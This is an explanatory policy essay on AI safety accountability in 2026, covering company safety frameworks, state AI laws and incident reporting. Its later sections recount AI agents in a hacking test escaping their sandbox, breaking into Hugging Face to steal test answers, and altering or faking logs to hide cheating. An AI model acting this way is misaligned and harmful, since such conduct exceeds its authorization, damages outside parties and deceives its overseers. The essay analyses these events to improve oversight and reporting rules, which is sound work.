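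In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because the software could miss construction zones and closed ramps on freeways. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that cars had driven into closed zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. In July, the head of NHTSA told driverless-car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026)).

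The freeway problem came back in the fall, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions near the construction site. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that the company also stopped using freeways in its other markets, and that this was its second halt in California that year.

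Waymo then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars twice on the same day, once over closed freeway lanes and once over police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It was still working on the remedy for closed lanes when it announced that recall, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

A software update can reach every car within days, much faster than an airline can refit its jets. But the June recall did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes, and the remedy was in effect tested on public freeways. The DMV acted before anyone was hurt, and it could limit the ban to the roads where the fault appeared. The ban stays until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), so the company has a reason to find a lasting remedy. Claims Journal's *US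 Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that federal officials are also preparing rules on how driverless cars must behave.

### Why cars are easier than general-purpose AI

A car crash happens at a known place and time, and the people it injures usually know at once that a car hit them. Police, hospitals and insurers keep records of it, so a company that doesn't report it is likely to be found out. Someone harmed by a general-purpose model may not discover the harm for months, or may never learn that a model was involved. A person who loses money to a fraudulent email, for example, usually can't tell whether a model wrote it.

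Crashes are also easy to compare, because miles are a reasonable measure of how far a car drives and human drivers provide a benchmark. Counting a chatbot's conversations is less useful, because one may be about a recipe and the next about a suicidal crisis. People suing over chatbots and the companies they sue also disagree about what counts as harm and what caused it.

Finally, Waymo operates its own cars for a single purpose, and a regulator can keep them off freeways while allowing them on city streets. A general-purpose model does thousands of different jobs for customers its developer may know little about. The developer is often in a position closer to Ford's than to Waymo's. Ford learned from social media about a death in a crash involving one of its customers.

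## AI companies' safety commitments and how they have been kept

Outsiders can check Waymo's safety claims against crash reports and insurance records. Until 2026, no American law required developers of general-purpose models to publish anything comparable, so the public had to rely on what the companies promised and chose to disclose.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous behavior, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to reward people who report flaws, label AI-generated content, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change.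 Nine more companies had signed by July 2024, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises, and the number of signatories later rose to 20. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that set its own limits on severe risks. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those limits. About a dozen companies had published frameworks by March 2025.

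### A threshold, a test and a response

A framework starts with a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. The company tests whether each new model has reached the threshold, and promises a particular response if it has.

To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, a company might first ask it hundreds of questions about laboratory problems. If the model does well, the company might have volunteers plan the production of a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and compare the plans. If the model helps a lot, the company adds filters that block dangerous answers and tightens security to stop anyone stealing the model's weights.

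The table gives one example from each company's framework as it stood in 2025. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and xAI is Elon Musk's AI company.

| Company | First published | Example of a threshold | Promised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | The model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a chemical or biological weapon | Stronger security and safeguards against misuse |
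| OpenAI | December 2023 | The model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Safeguards before release |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | The model could help attackers do severe additional harm through cyberattacks | Tighter security and a review of safeguards before release |
| Meta | February 2025 | The model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack | Stop development |
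| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as ones about weapons | No release until the rate falls |

For each of these commitments, the company chooses the threshold, designs the test and decides what the result means. A threshold can be precise and still be lenient: xAI set a limit on dishonesty that would let it release a model that lied in almost half the cases on one benchmark.

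### Grading the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. For each of the 16 signatories, they looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. A company scored zero on any question for which they did not find enough evidence.

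The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13 percent. Companies did worst at protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The audit is best read as a measure of how much an outsider could verify, which on average was about half. A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish, and companies have good reason not to describe their defenses against theft of model weights. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Nor does a high score show that signing changed what a company did, since it might have done the same things anyway.

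The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, found a similar problem with the AI Elections Accord, a 2024 pledge by technology companies to combat deceptive election content. The accord did not require signers to report their progress, and outsiders often could not verify the progress some of them claimed.

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, published grades that experts had given eight AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or lower. The experts based the grades on their own view of good practice as well as on whether companies had kept their commitments.

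### Kept, late and rewritten

In May 2025, Anthropic kept one of its more important promises, though no regulator required it to. It released a new model, Claude Opus 4, with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for weapons-related capabilities. But in the same month, Anthropic narrowed its required security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

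Companies have been less reliable about publishing test results on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI had promised a final version of its safety framework by May 10, 2025, but published it in August. In the meantime, it released Grok 4 without a safety report.

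In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a four-year project on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the project's team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders left, and said that other research groups would continue the work. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Companies have also revised their frameworks to account for what competitors do. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that whether it adopted some of its measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April, OpenAI changed its framework to allow it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, would announce the adjustment, and would still protect the public better than the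 rival did.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its original policy's unconditional commitment to pause training if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

This argument has some force when the danger is misuse. If a rival already sells an equally capable model with no safeguards, criminals can use that one, and a second company's restraint prevents little harm. The argument is weaker when each model adds its own danger, for example because it might escape its developer's control.

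Conditional promises are also fragile. Suppose five companies each promise to keep a safeguard unless another company drops it, and each has a 10 percent chance of dropping it in a given year for reasons of its own. The chance that all five keep it that year is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. In the other 41 percent of cases, at least one company drops it, which frees the rest to do the same.

### What Anthropic said about its own speed

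Anthropic's new policy also committed it to publish regular reports on the risks from its models. One of these risks is that AI could speed up AI research so much that safety work cannot keep up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold for this risk in the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

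METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the first report, from February. METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about this risk, and expected the company to revise the public version.

Anthropic's second report came out in August. In the public version, the company described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

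METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) endorsed Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. "Not yet" fairly described Anthropic's central estimate, but it was firmer than what the company had written privately, and this was the one number that determined whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could not settle the matter with a test because models had become too good for its best tests to measure the difference.

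On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the staff on the study judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason if faster progress is dangerous, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

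Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Early in November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so Anthropic had a strong legal reason to be accurate.

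METR had much less power than air crash investigators. It saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it, and Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's findings. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it publicly questioned whether the company was still below its threshold. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to their models. It does not list xAI among these companies.

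### The case for letting companies write the rules

Without Anthropic's policy, METR would have had no threshold to compare its findings with. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi, who had been skeptical of such reports, came to value them because Anthropic revealed a lot that it did not have to. For example, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. A company that had never promised to report on its safeguards could have fixed the gap without disclosing it.

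Voluntary frameworks also gave legislators a model to follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes. All nine include a written framework, an assessment of each model's risks, measures to reduce those risks, and at least partial publication of the framework.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory disclosure is the right starting point because detailed rules could not keep up with the technology. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi and others (2026), adds that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. Independent expertise is scarce, and one person who worked on the study has since moved to Anthropic and another to OpenAI.

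But the companies also influenced which laws passed. CSIS found that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing practice passed. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to its successor in July 2025 and then removed it, and New York's legislators dropped a similar rule after fierce opposition. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the California law. The laws' resemblance to the companies' frameworks therefore reflects both good ideas and industry influence.

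Self-assessment did not make chemical companies in the Responsible Care program clean up faster than others. In AI, competition further weakens self-assessment, because the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for a company that may lose customers while it delays a release.

### When the promise becomes law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a framework, review it annually and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes the results of their catastrophic risk assessment, as Brookings explains. The law covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. It also requires developers to report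 critical safety incidents to the state.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks and about whether a company is following its framework. A company has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

The law requires developers to keep their safety commitments but largely lets them choose what to commit to. A developer that relaxes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not prohibit a framework from including a clause that relaxes the developer's safeguards when a rival relaxes its own.

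New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. An earlier version of the bill proposed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations, according to CCIA, a technology trade association. The final law cut them to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois has since passed a law, the only one of the three that requires developers to hire outside auditors. The effect of these audits will depend largely on what the auditors examine. Responsible Care's auditors checked management systems instead of emissions, and their audits made little measurable difference.

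### What a breach costs

California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. OpenAI said its revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

If a new model raised OpenAI's revenue by 2 percent, or about $1.1 million a day, a one-day delay to finish a promised test would cost the company more in lost revenue than the largest fine for skipping the test.

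A company could face several fines at once, and it might also lose customers if a breach were proven. Boeing and Cruise lost far more in business than they paid in fines. But much of that loss came after regulators grounded Boeing's airplanes and suspended Cruise's permits, and SB 53 gives California no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. The company promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would place the model in one of three tiers for each risk, and the tier would determine the safeguards.

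The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged in September that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not published tiers for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had tested the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest rating under that framework. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework does not assess loss of control.

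If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it may have followed its framework, and the dispute would be about how much of the assessment it had to publish. If it never assigned them, it is harder to see how it complied. Either way, three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. His office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), says he was also monitoring whether the wider industry obeyed state law. OpenAI also had some binding obligations to Bonta. When he cleared its restructuring in 2025, it agreed to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California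 attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments under close monitoring, and that it did not follow its own internal policies. The complaint's first page lists claims under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

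The older law could lead to larger total penalties. It allows at most $2,500 per violation, but a court can count each misleading statement as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and the state's false-advertising law for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

A large penalty for misleading safety claims would encourage developers to make accurate claims, but also to promise less. SB 53 limits how much they can leave out by listing the subjects a safety framework has to cover, though it lets each company decide how strict to be.

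## The 2026 OpenAI intrusion at Hugging Face: who noticed, who had to report

The break-in that led to the California attorney general's investigation happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which drove most of the attack, was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI ran both as agents, which work through long tasks on their own using ordinary computer tools. It had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers, and kept the agents in a test environment with no direct internet connection. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test.

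OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets that its users download. But the agents obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code.

### Eight weeks of warnings

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

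| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Reached the internet without permission during training | An internal OpenAI team noticed |
| June 27 | Probed OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff on call traced it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded an internal service they had taken control of | OpenAI shut the service down, closed the holes it had found and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
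| July 8 | Reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect it |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert |
| July 20–21 | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face, and made the link public the next day |

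The June 27 alert came eleven days before the agents got out again. OpenAI's instruments had worked, and staff had correctly traced the activity to a hacking test, then decided to let the test continue. The agents were also leaving one another messages inside OpenAI's network, but the managers responsible for incident response did not understand how important that was.

The repairs in early July addressed the software faults that responders had found, but not the agents' tendency to look for new ones. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting answers in unintended ways. It conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

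Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, when its monitoring software, which uses AI to sort security alerts, flagged it. Staff then had AI models analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They tried commercial models first, but safety filters that could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker blocked the requests. Staff then used an open-weight model on Hugging Face's own computers. The company reported the attack to law enforcement and the public without knowing whose model was responsible.

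OpenAI's first announcement said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the July 19 alert, but the alert concerned agents inside OpenAI's own systems and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Establishing what had happened took evidence from both companies. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that these were the stolen credentials and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its own records.

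The table is probably incomplete. A September news report tied OpenAI to an earlier incident, in May, in which thousands of its agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) adds that the European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. In a letter to the company, reproduced by Capitol Releases (2026), a lawmaker cites an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

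### Did OpenAI have to tell anyone?

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. Officials applied California's law to the breach because it was already in force. New York's does not take effect until 2027.

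| Category | How it applies to the breach |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results | No injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | The damage was far below the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results | OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was injured |
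| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The breach comes closer to the second category than the dollar figure suggests, because California's law lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the dangers it covers. However, the breach did too little damage to qualify.

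A developer has to report under the fourth category only if all three of its parts apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to solve the task. Later evidence points toward deception. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating, and that they had written openly about this in their reasoning. METR also found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

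According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better. The exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack.

The last part, a materially greater catastrophic risk, is the hardest to settle. Stealing test answers is far less serious than killing 50 people. But OpenAI itself described the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, and told other organizations to change their defenses because of it.

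At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives these reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their findings. The case for the fourth category is stronger now, though a developer could still reasonably conclude that it did not have to report.

### What a report would have changed

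A developer in California has 15 days after discovering a qualifying incident to report it to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The public might learn little from these reports. Arnold and Llerena note that a developer has to provide little more than a date and a brief summary. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, and the state can share them with legislators and the governor after removing trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a report about the incidents reported to it.

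OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack a day after linking it to its own agents, so a 15-day duty to report that attack would have added almost nothing. A prompt report about the earlier warnings would have been more useful. If the June 27 alert had been reportable, the report would have been due by July 12, while the agents were inside Hugging Face. A report on the compromise that OpenAI found on July 5 would have been due by July 20. A wider definition of a reportable incident would not have helped prevent the attack unless it came with a shorter deadline and someone at the state able to act on the report.

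California also has a reporting channel that does not depend on an incident. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains how large developers send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could give officials some warning about a model that the public never sees, but they depend on how carefully the company assessed the risk.

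### The European definition

The European Union's AI Act also defines a serious incident by its harm: death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must report a serious incident within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach of rights.

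Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, have had a separate duty since August 2025 to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic signed sets deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. As written, the code therefore covers an attack like this one better than California's law does. But the AI Office could not enforce the Act's rules for these models until August 2, 2026, after the attack.

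But the Act exempts research, and that exemption applies more clearly to the unreleased research model than to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had offered in preview since June. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act extends that far.

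### Why a harm threshold misses near misses

Deaths and billion-dollar losses rarely stay secret, so if a law requires reports only of such events, the government mostly learns what it would have learned anyway. The law excludes failures that could give warning. Near Reagan National Airport, a rule limited to deaths and injuries would have covered the 2025 collision but none of the 15,214 close passes recorded before it.

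Reporting rules still need some threshold. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. AI agents cheat in tests so often that a duty to report every attempt would leave officials with too many trivial cases.

METR's collection of incidents suggests a better way to select cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes 44 incidents that METR published in May 2026, two months before the attack, in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. The developers had given METR access to internal models and confidential information. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots incidents on one scale for how far an agent knowingly exceeded the limits its user intended and another for what it did to avoid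 detection. Either scale could supply a reporting threshold that doesn't require anyone to be hurt.

Public databases can do this work only if companies disclose what happened. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to label news stories as incidents or hazards. Its entry on the OpenAI and Anthropic cases is *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). A database built from news stories cannot include an escape that is recorded only in a company's logs.

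### What other developers found in their logs

TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. The company found that in six runs, or about one in 23,500, Claude models had reached the live systems of a total of three outside organizations.

The circumstances differed from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left a connection open. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, kept going after it recognized that it had probably reached a real system. Anthropic later brought in METR to investigate.

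Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Mission Local reports that California's law did not cover the Anthropic and Meta cases either.

Anthropic already had evidence of these events but did not look for it until a competitor's accident prompted a search. Its disclosure included the number of runs searched, which made it more informative than a list of incidents alone. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell a company with safer agents from one that searched less thoroughly.

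### Officials turn to other laws

State attorneys general acted without waiting for the new AI laws to apply. In August, Iowa's attorney general led a group of 15 states that asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the tests until it could show that it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). In their letter, they said that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes (State attorneys general, 2026). Alabama sent a subpoena on August 24, and California's attorney general sued in November.

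Under these older laws, investigators can subpoena internal messages and test logs that a company might choose to leave out of an incident report. But they usually send subpoenas only after they know that something has gone wrong, and in July they knew because Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed the intrusion.

IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions.

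The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual revenue. Based on OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025, the maximum fine would be about $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

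### Proposals for wider reporting

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wants the law to cover models during training and testing. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information.

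The word "could" makes this an improvement, because it would include some near misses. The May events might have counted, since agents used other people's Hugging Face credentials without permission that month. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the July attack. But the definition depends on danger to outsiders, so a company could argue that it did not have to report the events of June 27 or July 5, which were the clearest warnings OpenAI had, because the agents were attacking OpenAI's own network.

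Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. That includes unexpected behavior, signs of advanced hacking or biological abilities, and safety or security failures. A developer could send a short notice first and a full account once it had dealt with the problem, and could combine less urgent cases in periodic reports. The government could adjust the categories and demand further details.

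This would have covered the June and July warnings, but "likely to change our understanding" is a vague standard for an engineer on call over a weekend, so the power to write detailed rules would be very important. Arnold and Llerena also warn that if the duty to report depends on a company's own risk assessments, and those assessments have no minimum standard, the company could avoid reporting by assessing less. Ford faced a similar incentive when it had to report only the crashes it knew about.

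Some California lawmakers think the state gave up a better law when Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2024. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that he believed the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have exposed weak monitoring or an unclear rule for stopping tests, though perhaps not in time.

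### An investigator with limited access

METR proposed on July 28 that companies systematically log such incidents and that independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

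OpenAI allowed a smaller version of this. According to METR's statement, reproduced by beSpacific (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They focused on July 7 to 13 and did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI investigated the problem and planned to fix it. They still produced a 91-page analysis, compared with 37 pages from OpenAI, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

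These limits excluded the questions an air crash investigator would consider most important. After the collision near Washington, the NTSB asked who had seen the warnings and why nobody had acted on them. METR and Redwood could explain much of what the agents did, but the decision to let the test continue on June 27 fell outside their main period of study. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

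OpenAI did not have to allow an outside investigation, and one with these limits is better than none. Arnold and Llerena point out that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that share more information attract more scrutiny than those that share less. A legal duty to cooperate would remove that disadvantage. A government investigator would also need the power to demand records and interview staff without the company's consent, and enough specialists to understand what it found.

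Outsiders can also check whether the repairs worked. METR's *Updates* page reports that a METR employee and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Checking the repairs is the last step of a feedback loop, and companies can easily skip it once a published plan of action has satisfied the public.

### An exchange modeled on aviation

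On August 4, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, helped launch another proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Member companies would report when an AI system enters someone else's computers without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it isn't authorized. They would also report certain near misses and preserve the evidence. SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend remedies.

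Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the alliance behind SAFE has more than 120 members, including Nvidia and Cisco. Members would warn affected organizations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days when appropriate, and describe their remedies within 90 days. The draft says "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a company whose agents acted as though they were in a simulation would still have to report.

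The short deadline could have made a difference. If OpenAI had been a member of SAFE and had treated the June 27 alert as a near miss, its report would have been due on July 2, six days before the agents got out again. But the staff on call did not think the event was serious enough to stop the test, so they might not have reported it. SAFE could have asked questions and warned other members, but it would have had no power to stop the test.

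Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, compares SAFE to NASA's reporting system for pilots and compares the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder. The comparison is loose because NASA's system relies on voluntary reports rather than flight recorders.

The larger difference is how much immunity benefits whoever reports. Pilots who report a mistake are protected from a penalty they might well face, because radar may have caught the mistake. If an AI company stops a rogue agent inside its own network, the only record may be the company's own. The company is then unlikely to be penalized, so immunity would give it little reason to report.

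SAFE has no formal legal protection for companies that disclose damaging details. Its supporters are relying on cybersecurity teams' habit of sharing information about threats, and an Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But most of that sharing concerns outside attackers. A report about a company's own agents is closer to an admission of fault, and lawyers for a victim or a state could try to obtain it.

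Hugging Face is a partial exception to the rule that developers hold the only records, because it had logs of the attack on its own systems. But it could not tell from those logs whose agents were responsible, and found out only when OpenAI came forward. After a near miss, there may be no victim with records.

Any protection for companies should probably exclude real break-ins. Under the pilots' rule, which excludes accidents, the attack on Hugging Face would get no immunity, but an honest report about June 27 could qualify. The law could also protect engineers who report their own misjudgments while leaving the company liable. That would be closer to the pilots' rule, since the FAA's promise covers individuals, and the company would still have a financial reason to be careful.

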